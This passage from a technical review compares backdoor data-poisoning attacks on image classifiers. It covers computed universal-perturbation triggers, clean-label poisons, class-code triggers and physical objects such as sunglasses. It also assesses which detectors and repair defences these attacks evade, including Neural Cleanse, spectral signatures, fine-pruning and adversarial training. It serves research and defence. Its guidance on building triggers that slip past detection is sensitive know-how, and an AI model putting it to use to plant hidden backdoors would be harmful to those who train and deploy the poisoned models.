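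$$12 \times 128^2 = 196{,}608 = 3{,}072 \times 8^2$$

Trigger sizes can be compared by summing the squared changes to each pixel. On a 32×32 image, a 2×2 patch that changes each pixel by 128 levels has the same sum as a UAP that changes every pixel by 8 levels. An 8×8 patch with the same contrast matches a UAP of 32 levels. A Blended trigger that changes every pixel by 15 levels has about three and a half times the sum of the 8-level UAP. If a UAP works better than a trigger with an equal sum, either the network responds more strongly to its pattern or the UAP already worked to some extent on a clean model.

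### A computed patch against an arbitrary one

Lederer and colleagues came closest to this standard on CIFAR-10. They compared the arbitrary coloured patch of *Sleeper Agent* with a patch of the same size, 8×8 pixels, that they had optimised on the proxy. In both cases they poisoned 1% of the training set, kept the labels correct and computed the poisons by gradient alignment on the same trained proxies, which had the victim's architecture.

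| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary patch | 57.42% | 15.00% | 25.25% |
| Computed patch | 95.92% | 41.68% | 97.35% |
| Arbitrary patch, complete Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% |

Computing the patch raised the ASR by 45.76 percentage points on average. Only the trigger differed between the first two rows, so it must account for the gain. But the table doesn't show how often the computed patch fools a clean model. Lederer and colleagues measured that rate at 46% to 74% for their whole-image triggers. If the computed patch already fooled a clean VGG11 on 70% of images, poisoning added only 27 points, hardly more than the 25.25% that the arbitrary patch reached in total.

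Both attacks need a proxy model for gradient alignment, so the experiment tests whether an attacker who already has a proxy should also use it to make the trigger. This leaves open whether an attacker with a plain BadNets patch should train a proxy.

The last row gives figures that Lederer and colleagues took from *Sleeper Agent*, whose attacker also retrains the proxy and uses several proxies. They write that they outperformed *Sleeper Agent* without these steps. Their patch did so on two networks, but on MobileNetV2 it fell 34 points short, and only their whole-image perturbation beat *Sleeper Agent* there. An attacker can evidently make up for an arbitrary trigger by putting more work into the poisons. No row combines a computed patch with retraining.

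Computed triggers also beat arbitrary ones of the same size in Zhao and colleagues' video attack, but only at the smaller budget in Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

### Poisons from few classes or another source

Li and colleagues also tested BadNets, Blended and a UAP when the attacker has images from only some of the classes, using CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 victim models. For each trigger, they poisoned 1,000 images drawn from fewer and fewer classes. The ASR fell as the number of classes shrank, and it fell most for Blended.

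In a companion experiment, they replaced more and more of the CIFAR-10 poisons with ImageNet photographs and tested the backdoor on CIFAR-10 images. The ASR fell again, and again it fell most for Blended. They poisoned 1,000 images each with BadNets and Blended but only 500 with the UAP. The smaller number put the UAP at a disadvantage, but its proxy had trained on the victim's entire training set, which an attacker limited to ImageNet photographs would not have. The experiment therefore doesn't show what such an attacker would gain by computing a UAP.

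Li and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on CIFAR-100 with the two CLIP triggers, which this attacker could compute. Both triggers beat BadNets and Blended as the number of classes and the share of in-domain images varied. They also did so when the restrictions were combined, for example with 500 poisoned images from three classes, only a quarter of them in-domain. However, Li and colleagues did not test the triggers on models trained without poisoned data.

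Li and colleagues attribute Blended's larger losses to entanglement between the picture's features and those of ordinary images. The formulas for BadNets and Blended suggest how this might happen. Suppose part of the network detects the trigger by taking a weighted sum $v^\top x$ of the pixel values. A patch overwrites its pixels, so a detector that looks only at those pixels gives the same answer for every triggered image. A detector for Blended gives

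$$v^\top T(x,t) = 0.15\,v^\top t + 0.85\,v^\top x$$

The second term depends on the photograph underneath. If every poison shows a car, the victim can learn a detector that works on cars but fails on frogs. The problem is worse when the trigger picture has the same large, smooth shapes as the photographs, because $v^\top x$ then varies more from image to image.

A UAP also leaves the photograph in place, so it should have the same difficulty unless the network responds to it much more strongly than to a picture. Testing this would require a UAP made with a realistic proxy model and the same number of poisoned examples for each trigger.

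### Which trigger is harder to see

Attackers compute a trigger partly because they expect it to be less visible. Li and colleagues measured visibility on ImageNet-50, a selection of 50 ImageNet classes, using two standard scores that are higher when the poisoned image is closer to the original. The figures below are for poisons drawn from all classes.

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 32.18 dB | 0.995 |
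| Blended | 21.68 dB | 0.794 |
| CLIP-UAP | 33.11 dB | 0.719 |
| CLIP-CFA | 32.74 dB | 0.707 |

CLIP-UAP is the least visible of the four by one score and the second most visible by the other. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared change per pixel value, MSE:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A PSNR of 33.11 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 5.6 levels, and Blended's 21.68 dB to about 21 levels. PSNR takes no account of where the changes are. A patch that alters a few pixels drastically can have the same PSNR as a perturbation that alters all of them slightly, which is roughly what happened with BadNets and CLIP-UAP. (Even if every pixel of a 2×2 patch went from black to white, a 224×224 image would keep a PSNR of about 41 dB. The BadNets patch must therefore have covered a larger share of the image here than 2×2 pixels.)

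The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. With the usual constants, its three factors reduce to two:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \left(1-\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{C_1+\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\right)\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{x-y}^2}{C_2+\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an image's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{x-y}^2$ the variance of the difference between the two images, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software normally computes the index in small windows and averages the results. A patch trigger affects only the few windows it touches, so the rest stay at 1 and the average is 0.995. A UAP affects every window and lowers the index most in smooth ones. For example, noise of 5.6 levels that is uncorrelated with the image lowers the second factor to about 0.71 in clear sky whose brightness varies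 by 3 levels, but only to 0.99 in foliage that varies by 50 levels.

A faint texture in the sky lowers an image's SSIM score, while a bright square in the corner barely changes it, although a person looking through the training set might well spot the square first. Li and colleagues think their triggers look more natural than those of BadNets and Blended, and show sample images in support, but they did not ask a panel of viewers to judge.

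They also report that erasing the clean features improves SSIM, from 0.719 to 0.843 for CLIP-UAP, and hardly affects PSNR. These scores can't reflect the whole change to the image. Erasing adds a second perturbation of up to 8 levels, which should have lowered the PSNR of the BadNets images by several decibels, but their PSNR went from 32.18 to 32.19. They probably compared erased images with and without the trigger, which leaves out the change made by erasing.

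### Triggers built from class codes

The many-to-many attack of Schneider and colleagues, in which the attacker can choose any target class at test time, falls between picking a pattern at will and optimising one on a proxy. It derives each class's trigger from the features of a pretrained image encoder, but does not use the encoder's gradients to optimise the trigger's pixels. The attacker runs 25 images of each class through the encoder, compresses the resulting features to 30 numbers, and averages them for each class. Each average becomes a 1 if it is above the average over all classes, and a 0 otherwise. The attacker then draws the 30 bits as black and white squares, which cover 3.8% of the image, or blends them over the whole image as coloured rectangles.

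Their comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The baseline trigger is a grid of randomly coloured squares for each class. Both attacks use the same trigger size and position, the same number of poisons and the same victim model, and both change the labels.

| Classes | Poisons | Poisons per class | ASR, class codes | ASR, random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
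| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The random squares failed completely with five or fewer poisons per class, and worked perfectly or nearly so with six or more. The codes have a large advantage only below six poisons per class, where they help because classes share them. A random pattern for one class appears in only a handful of images, but a given square of the code is black for many classes, so the victim has many more examples to learn its meaning from. Schneider and colleagues poisoned a single image in each of 100 classes and added poisons to the other 900. With the codes, the ASR for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70% as they added these poisons, but with random squares it did not rise.

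With eight poisons per class, sharing becomes a disadvantage. Similar classes can end up with the same code, so thirty bits do not separate all 1,000 classes, and the ASR stays below 96%. The random squares also depend on long training. The victim model learned them only after about 70 passes over the data, when it began to overfit, so it may never acquire that backdoor if training stops early.

Schneider and colleagues claim to control models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15% of the data, but their attack on a model of that size had an attack success rate of 47.31%.

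*IU*, the invisible successor that Lin and colleagues published in 2026, does optimise the pixels. It starts from the same class codes, links classes with similar codes, and feeds the result to a graph convolutional network, which passes information along these links and outputs one perturbation per class. Lin and colleagues train the network so that each perturbation makes a public ResNet-18 predict the intended class on ordinary images, with a penalty if the PSNR falls below a set level. The result is in effect 1,000 targeted UAPs, computed together.

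With two poisons per class, IU had an ASR of 72.0%, against 0.4% for the older attack. But Lin and colleagues compared it only with the blended version of that attack. The patch version had reached 80.1% with the same number of poisons, so making the trigger invisible cost about eight points. (The 91.3% in their abstract, where it stands next to a poisoning rate of 0.16%, comes from experiments at 0.62%.)

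Which trigger is less visible again depends on the measure. At a PSNR of 28.70 dB, IU was more than 9 dB better than the blended codes but had a lower SSIM (0.785 against 0.824). IU scored better on both measures only when its PSNR was 30 dB or higher.

Fooling the proxy was not enough to make these triggers work. At 0.62% poisoning and 30 dB, removing the links between classes cut the ASR from 91.3% to 15.13%. Two other kinds of graph network gave 27.05% and 0.08%. Lin and colleagues explain that success on the proxy during trigger training did not carry over to victims trained on the poisons. They do not report how often IU's triggers work on a clean victim. That figure could be substantial, since they computed the triggers to fool a clean ResNet-18 and then attacked a ResNet-18.

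### Objects as triggers

A perturbation of a few levels per pixel requires digital access to the image at test time. An attacker in front of somebody else's camera doesn't have that access, but can wear or hold a trigger, such as Chen and colleagues' purple sunglasses.

Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), photographed ten volunteers with objects such as sunglasses and a fake beard, and cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The victims fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognise faces or animals. The ASR is the share of source-class photographs containing the real object that the victim's network assigned to the target class. The table gives the results when the victim fine-tuned the whole network, with 26 to 30 poisoned images in each case.

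| Object | Photos of the object, changed labels | Pasted picture of the object, changed labels | Computed perturbations, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.5% | 17.3% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 100.0% | 59.5% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 73.0% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 56.4% | 1.2% | 61.5% |

The attack in the first column needs no proxy model or computation. The attacker takes photographs and mislabels them. A pasted picture of a tennis ball did much worse than a real one, because the picture looks the same in every poisoned image, while a real ball varies in size, position and lighting. A UAP is also a static pattern, so it would probably work no better in front of a camera. Dao and colleagues note that Narcissus has a physical version, but it uses conspicuous computed patches.

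With correct labels, the attack uses proxy models, even though the trigger object is still made without one. The poisons in the last column are ordinary images of the target class, without the object, which the attacker perturbs by up to 16/255 using gradient matching on three proxies of the victim's architecture, much as in *Sleeper Agent*. When Dao and colleagues simply pasted the tennis ball or phone into correctly labelled images, the ASR was 0.1% or less.

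The last column leads the first by two to five points on the animal photographs, but this is weak evidence that perturbing correctly labelled images works better than mislabelling photographs. Dao and colleagues computed the perturbations from half of all the photographs with the object, far more than the 30 or so that went into the mislabelled poisons. They then tested on all the photographs, including the half used for the perturbations.

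### Cost, choice of target and wrong guesses about the victim

A UAP takes little time to compute. On an A100 graphics card, Li and colleagues needed 0.7 minutes to compute an ordinary UAP for 500 poisons and 1 minute for CLIP-UAP. For 2,000 poisons the times were 2.9 and 4 minutes, presumably because they computed the trigger on the images they were going to poison. BadNets took no measurable time. The times for the ordinary UAP probably exclude training the proxy, which takes longer than computing the trigger and requires suitable data. IU took an hour and 44 minutes on a newer H100 card, but produced 1,000 triggers in that time.

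The attacker also has to choose a target class before computing a trigger such as CLIP-UAP, and has to compute it again for each new target. With a BadNets patch, a Blended picture or CLIP-CFA, the attacker can choose the target after making the trigger. Some targets are harder to reach than others. In the IU experiments, the ASR was at least 95% for 643 of the 1,000 classes and below 50% for 45 of them.

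A wrong guess about the victim's architecture weakens an attack more if the attack relies heavily on the proxy. BadNets, which adds a patch to mislabelled images, requires no guess. The most affected attacks use an arbitrary trigger and compute the poisons by matching gradients. Dao and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the target class with the tennis ball as the trigger. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 had an ASR of 81.5% on a ResNet-18, but 0.4% or less on MobileNetV2, VGG11 and a small transformer. An ensemble of all four architectures raised the ASR to between 87% and 94% on the three convolutional networks, but the ensemble always included the victim's architecture.

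Lederer and colleagues quote Sleeper Agent results of 63.11% on ResNet-18, 55.28% on VGG11 and 42.40% on MobileNetV2 when the ensemble excluded the victim's architecture. Their attack, using a UAP and a single proxy with a different architecture from the victim's, did better in five of six proxy-victim pairings. The exception was a MobileNetV2 proxy with a ResNet-18 victim, so their statement that their attack "consistently outperforms" Sleeper Agent is a little too strong.

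UAPs can also fail when the victim is a different type of network. With two poisons per class, IU's triggers, computed on a convolutional network, had an ASR of 79.35% on the larger ResNet-50 but 5.10% on a vision transformer. With eight, the ASR on the transformer rose to 75.37%. More poisons can make up for a poorly matched proxy, probably because the victim then learns the pattern from the poisons and depends less on any sensitivity it shares with the proxy.

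### Where each kind of trigger does better

If the attacker can change labels and add several hundred poisons, a proxy-free trigger already works well, and a computed one can improve on it only a little. A computed trigger can even do worse, as it did on aerial photographs, for which the general CLIP was a poor proxy. There, a plain patch beat both CLIP triggers when the poisons came from all classes. A fixed pattern is also safer for an attacker who knows little about the victim or hasn't chosen a target class.

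Computed triggers have the clearest advantage when the labels must stay correct and the trigger must be faint. The advantage also seems larger with few poisons, but in that case the trigger's success on an unpoisoned model can account for most of the ASR.

Class codes are useful to an attacker who wants a choice among thousands of targets and can poison only a few images for each. With a single target, nothing is shared between classes, so the code is just another arbitrary patch. If the attacker can't edit the image at test time, a real object is the better trigger. About 30 photographs of such an object, with their labels changed, were enough to fool a face-recognition model almost every time.

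## Detecting and removing these backdoors

The victim can look for poisoned images before training, change the training, or examine and repair the finished model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on the finished model and 33% during training. Researchers had tested most of these defences on visible patches, and a faint pattern over the whole image violates some of their assumptions.

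### Searching a model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known defences, needs only the finished model and some clean images. The victim doesn't know which class is the target, or whether there is one. For each class $c$, the defence therefore searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that send clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, c\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

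An attacker could compute a patch trigger in almost the same way. The last term favours small masks. If the model has learned a 2×2 patch as a shortcut to "bird", a tiny mask should be enough for "bird", while the other classes need much larger ones. To find a class that stands out, the defender compares the mask sizes $s_c$:

$$z_c = 0.6745\,\frac{s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)}{\mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the factor 0.6745 puts $z_c$ on roughly the scale of standard deviations. If the masks for ten classes cover 12, 50, 54, 57, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75 pixels, the median is 61 and the MAD is 6. The class with 12 pixels then has a $z_c$ of −5.5, while the others lie between −1.3 and 1.6. The defender then stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and trains the model on them with their true labels.

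In *Narcissus*, Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 clean images to run this search on a CIFAR-10 model containing their backdoor. The search flagged none of the ten classes, although the trigger had an ASR of 97.10%. They explain that no small mask can capture a trigger that covers the whole image. The searches for the other nine classes also returned large patterns, so the true target's pattern did not stand out.

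Detectors can still catch some whole-image triggers, however. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on poisoned models, and found that they caught successful AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. Both attacks compute one perturbation on a proxy model, and AdvDoor was presented mainly as a way to evade detectors. AdvDoor changes the labels of its poisoned images, which may create a stronger shortcut for a detector's search to find. The test covered only ten poisoned models, but it was independent of both attacks. *UIBDiffusion* (2025) extends UAP triggers to image-generating diffusion models and reports that existing defences missed them.

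A defender could leave out the mask and search directly for a faint perturbation that pushes inputs toward each class. But clean models have universal perturbations too, so finding one is evidence of a backdoor only if it is smaller than one would expect from a clean model.

Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) observed that UAPs need less perturbation when computed on backdoored models than on clean ones, because they tend to exploit the planted shortcut. Their paper, *Universal Soldier*, uses this difference to detect backdoors. In tests on 240 models, it reports that the detector performed comparably to or better than the best existing ones.

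Searching for a UAP trigger should work better when poisoning has made the trigger much more effective. Without poisoning, Liao and colleagues' traffic-sign triggers needed four times the perturbation budget to work as well, and a search could detect that gap. Lederer and colleagues' triggers already fooled clean models often, so a search would have a much smaller gap to detect.

### False alarms on clean models

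The largest body of evidence on false alarms comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models without telling the teams which ones had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. But in nine of the twelve rounds it analyses, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams.

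To test whether those clean models had real weaknesses that resembled backdoors, Reese and colleagues optimised patches on both clean and poisoned models in a round with traffic signs. Patches 48 pixels wide in the background of a 256-pixel image consistently fooled both kinds. Small patches on the sign itself, which matched the form of the planted triggers, did much worse. The researchers reported that none of these small patches had an ASR above 80% unless it had in effect rediscovered a planted trigger, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

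They conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the competition's results, but they tested patches here, not whole-image perturbations. The models in that round also had some adversarial training against such perturbations. Larger patches separated clean from poisoned models less well, so a search that can change every pixel may well produce more false alarms.

Filtering the model's inputs avoids part of this problem. An input that carries a universal perturbation is an attack whether or not anyone planted a backdoor, so flagging it is not a false alarm. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes a filter in which the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy loses much of its ability to classify ordinary images but keeps the backdoor, so an input is suspicious if the copy and the original still agree on it.

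The method also worked for triggers that fool clean models. One such trigger worked 99.2% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model that had not been poisoned. Fine-tuning reduced the copy's accuracy from 94.2% to 44.8%, but the trigger still worked 95.3% of the time. The filter ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one 92.3% of the time, compared with an average of 99.0% for planted backdoors.

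In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the same defence did much worse. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate across attacks and architectures was still 66.8%. They ran every defence with its default settings, which treats the defences equally but may underrate one that needs tuning for each dataset.

### Finding the poisoned images

A victim who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Many methods first train a model on the suspect data and then examine the model's internal features, class by class.

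For *spectral signatures*, the defender takes the feature vector $h_i$ of every image labelled "bird", subtracts the average $\bar h$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most. Each image gets a score:

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender discards the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. This works if the poisons create the direction $v$. Suppose a trigger moves the features of a share $q$ of the class by a distance $D$. The variance in that direction then grows by $q(1-q)D^2$. If the clean variance there is 1 and $D$ is 5, poisoning a tenth of the class adds 2.25, which may be enough to stand out. Poisoning 25 images out of 5,000 adds only 0.12, which ordinary differences between birds can easily hide.

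Correct labels also make $D$ smaller, since the poisoned images really do show birds. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* likewise describes clean-label poisons as so close to legitimate images that ordinary spectral filters fail to catch them.

*Activation clustering* uses the same features but divides each class into two groups of similar images. The defender hopes the poisoned images will form their own group, usually the smaller one, and discards that group. However, the algorithm always returns two groups, even if the class is clean, so the defender may discard clean images.

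These methods can also fail when the trigger is not a computed perturbation. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) used objects already present in photographs as triggers. On average, spectral signatures identified 65.0% of the poisoned images, and activation clustering identified 9.7%.

Training loss can also help identify poisoned images. Turner and colleagues found mislabelled poisons among the images with the highest loss. Models often learn a trigger faster than anything else, so Anti-Backdoor Learning instead sets aside the images with the lowest loss after a short period of training, then trains the model to forget them.

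Zeng and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with 25 Narcissus poisons. It set aside 500 images, of which only three were from the target class and none were poisoned. The final model had an attack success rate of 98.47%, and its accuracy had dropped from 89.54% to 83.27%. The poisons are correctly labelled bird images that the model recognises about as easily as other birds, so their loss does little to distinguish them.

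A frequency-based detector, which needs no trained classifier, did much better. Brightness changes mostly gradually in photographs, but computed perturbations often vary sharply from one pixel to the next, and the detector looks for that rapid variation. It caught 100% of the images that carried the basic Narcissus trigger. Its overall accuracy was 98.34%, which means that if half the test images were clean, it wrongly flagged about 3.3% of those.

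At that rate, a victim who screens CIFAR-10 would flag about 1,650 clean images along with the 25 poisons, and could discard them all and lose little. When Zeng and colleagues adapted a trigger to this detector, it caught only 58.96% of the altered images. But their main test of the adapted trigger used 400 poisons, 16 times as many, for an ASR of 90.30%. An attacker may therefore need more poisons even when the trigger can be adapted to the detector.

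### Repairing the model

Fine-pruning assumes that some neurons respond to the trigger and have little other use. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and trains the rest briefly on clean data to recover any lost accuracy.

The toy model with birds and frogs suggests why pruning might fail against a UAP. Pruning can remove $b$, the weight learned from the poisons, but a trigger that also moves the clean feature toward "bird" still raises the score through $a$, which the model needs in order to distinguish birds from frogs.

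Zeng and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered the ASR of Narcissus from 97.10% only to between 90.8% and 96.5%, depending on the settings. They suspect that the trigger activates the same neurons as real images of the target class. This result is weak evidence for their explanation because fine-pruning also fails against arbitrary triggers. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 99.92% after fine-pruning.

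Zeng and colleagues' better evidence comes from I-BAU, a defence that repeatedly computes a trigger on the model and trains the model to ignore it. They report that one round removes most earlier backdoors, but their own attack, Narcissus, kept some of its effect after 100 rounds. As the rounds went on, the computed patterns began to show recognisable features of the training images, and the model's accuracy fell. They conclude that removing their trigger would "inevitably hurt the model's performance".

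The link is plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong for a result from one defence applied to one poisoned model. The independent tests on CIFAR-100 don't clearly support the stronger claim. The two defences that reduced the ASR of Narcissus most, AIBD and Metasift, also cut accuracy to single digits, but this damage came mostly from the defences rather than the trigger. When Abad and colleagues ran the defences on data without any poison, average accuracy was only 3.6% for AIBD and 12.6% for Metasift. Trap and Replace left Narcissus with an ASR of about 22% at an accuracy of about 53%, close to its average of 55.3% without poison.

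A newer defence separates finding the backdoor's target class from removing the backdoor. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) attach a small set of extra weights to the frozen model and train them toward each class in turn. The target class should need only a small change that aligns well with the existing weights. They run this test once on clean images and once on images synthesised from the model, and settle on a single class only if both results agree. On 89 models trained on poisoned images with changed labels, at a 20% poisoning rate, the results agreed 69.7% of the time. When they agreed, the class was correct in 98.4% of cases.

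None of the methods Arazzi and Nocera tested could identify the target class of a Narcissus attack, but they report that removal worked once the class was known. For triggers spread over the whole image, their method trains the small add-on briefly on clean images. If this result holds up elsewhere, such triggers are harder to detect than to remove, and the amount of accuracy lost depends on the method of repair.

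### Changing how the model trains

*MixUp* trains the model on blends of two images and gives each blend a matching mixture of their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Blending scales both the trigger in $x_i$ and the share of the label "bird" by $\lambda$, so a model can still learn to associate the two.

Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) limits the influence of each training example. At every step, it shortens any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum over the batch $B$:

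$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

In the toy model, a mislabelled frog at first pushes the trigger's weight with a strength of 0.95. Clipping with $C = 0.2$ reduces this to 0.14. A correctly labelled bird pushes with a strength of only 0.05, and its gradient is already shorter than the limit, so clipping doesn't change it. Only the noise can hinder a clean-label poison, and it also hinders ordinary learning.

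Lederer and colleagues tested both methods and activation clustering against Silent Killer:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 82.64% |
| Activation clustering | 71.28% | 73.13% |
| DP-SGD | 91.16% | 84.36% |
| MixUp | 94.24% | 81.39% |

They write that the defences did not significantly weaken the attack. That seems right for MixUp and DP-SGD, but it seems to understate the effect of activation clustering. Without a defence, the attack's average ASR on the three CIFAR-10 architectures was between 90.65% and 98.52%. With activation clustering it was 71.28%, a drop of at least 19 points. Activation clustering also lowered the victim's accuracy by 9.5 points, which suggests that it discarded many clean images.

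DP-SGD normally lowers accuracy, but here the model was more accurate with it than without it. Lederer and colleagues probably used very little noise. When Gao and colleagues used DP-SGD against seven other attacks on CIFAR-10, none of which used a UAP as a trigger, average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 70.74%, and the average ASR was still 75.51%.

The inventors of an attack choose which defences to test and how to set them up, and they have little reason to look for settings that would stop it. Lederer and colleagues, though, picked defences that had worked against similar attacks. Defence papers are biased in favour of the defence. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence, and that few had been tested against clean-label attacks.

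### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand small perturbations, so it would seem the natural remedy for a UAP trigger. At every step, the victim computes the worst perturbation within the budget for each image and trains on the result:

$$\min_\Theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\Theta),\, y_i\big)$$

If the finished model classifies an image correctly under every change of up to ε, no trigger within that limit can make the model misclassify it. The ASR therefore cannot exceed the share of non-target images on which some perturbation within ε succeeds. This holds even if the training data was poisoned. But it covers only triggers within ε, and Narcissus uses changes of up to 48 levels at test time, well beyond the limits common in adversarial training.

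*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) proposed a narrower reading, in which robust models rely on different features and therefore learn triggers on correctly labelled images more readily. The toy model is consistent with this, because adversarial training makes birds harder to recognise, which keeps $1-p$ large and gives a patch on a bird more influence.

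Gao and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on the trigger and the budget. With a BadNets patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the ASR rose with the budget, reaching 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, but accuracy was only about 70%. Against the Blended trigger, a budget of only 4/255 cut the ASR from 98.47% to 4.56%, while accuracy fell from 94.50% to 87.17%. Random noise that lowered accuracy about as much left the ASR at 56.86%, so the further drop came from choosing the worst-case perturbations.

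They also combined small whole-image perturbations with slight distortions of the image's shape, which disrupt patches. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 2.44% and the average accuracy was 81.60%, almost 13 points below that of the undefended models. They did not test a UAP trigger, but the closest trigger they tested was Blended, which also covers the whole image. Adversarial training will therefore probably help against a faint UAP but may do harm against a patch. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still repeats the more general warning as a common observation of several later papers.

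Adversarial training also does not reliably remove the weaknesses that clean models already have. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined unpoisoned ImageNet models that had been adversarially trained. One had a natural backdoor with an ASR of 20%, but another, trained with three times the budget, had one with an ASR of 60%. In TrojAI, the clean models that misled many detectors also tended to have had stronger adversarial training. Adversarial training may therefore make a victim's finished model harder to audit.

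### Control over the data

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. They recommend combining several safeguards, including choosing data sources carefully, checking where models come from, filtering inputs and monitoring continually. They admit that no single organisation can fully vet the public data and models it relies on.

Adding trusted data may not help much, since Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Limiting how many images one source may contribute to a class is more promising, but the limit would have to be very low. Narcissus needed only three poisoned images on a face dataset, where a user may well supply every photograph in their own class.

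Records of where each image came from would also help reduce false alarms. A victim who suspects one source could train a second model without it, then compute the smallest universal perturbation toward each class on both models. The results from the second model would provide a baseline for how vulnerable an unpoisoned model is, which a search for UAP triggers otherwise lacks. If one class needed a much smaller perturbation only when the suspect source was included, the victim would have good reason to discard that source. None of the studies discussed here tried this, and training a large model twice is expensive. The victim would still need an input filter against triggers that work without poisoning, such as CleanSheet's.
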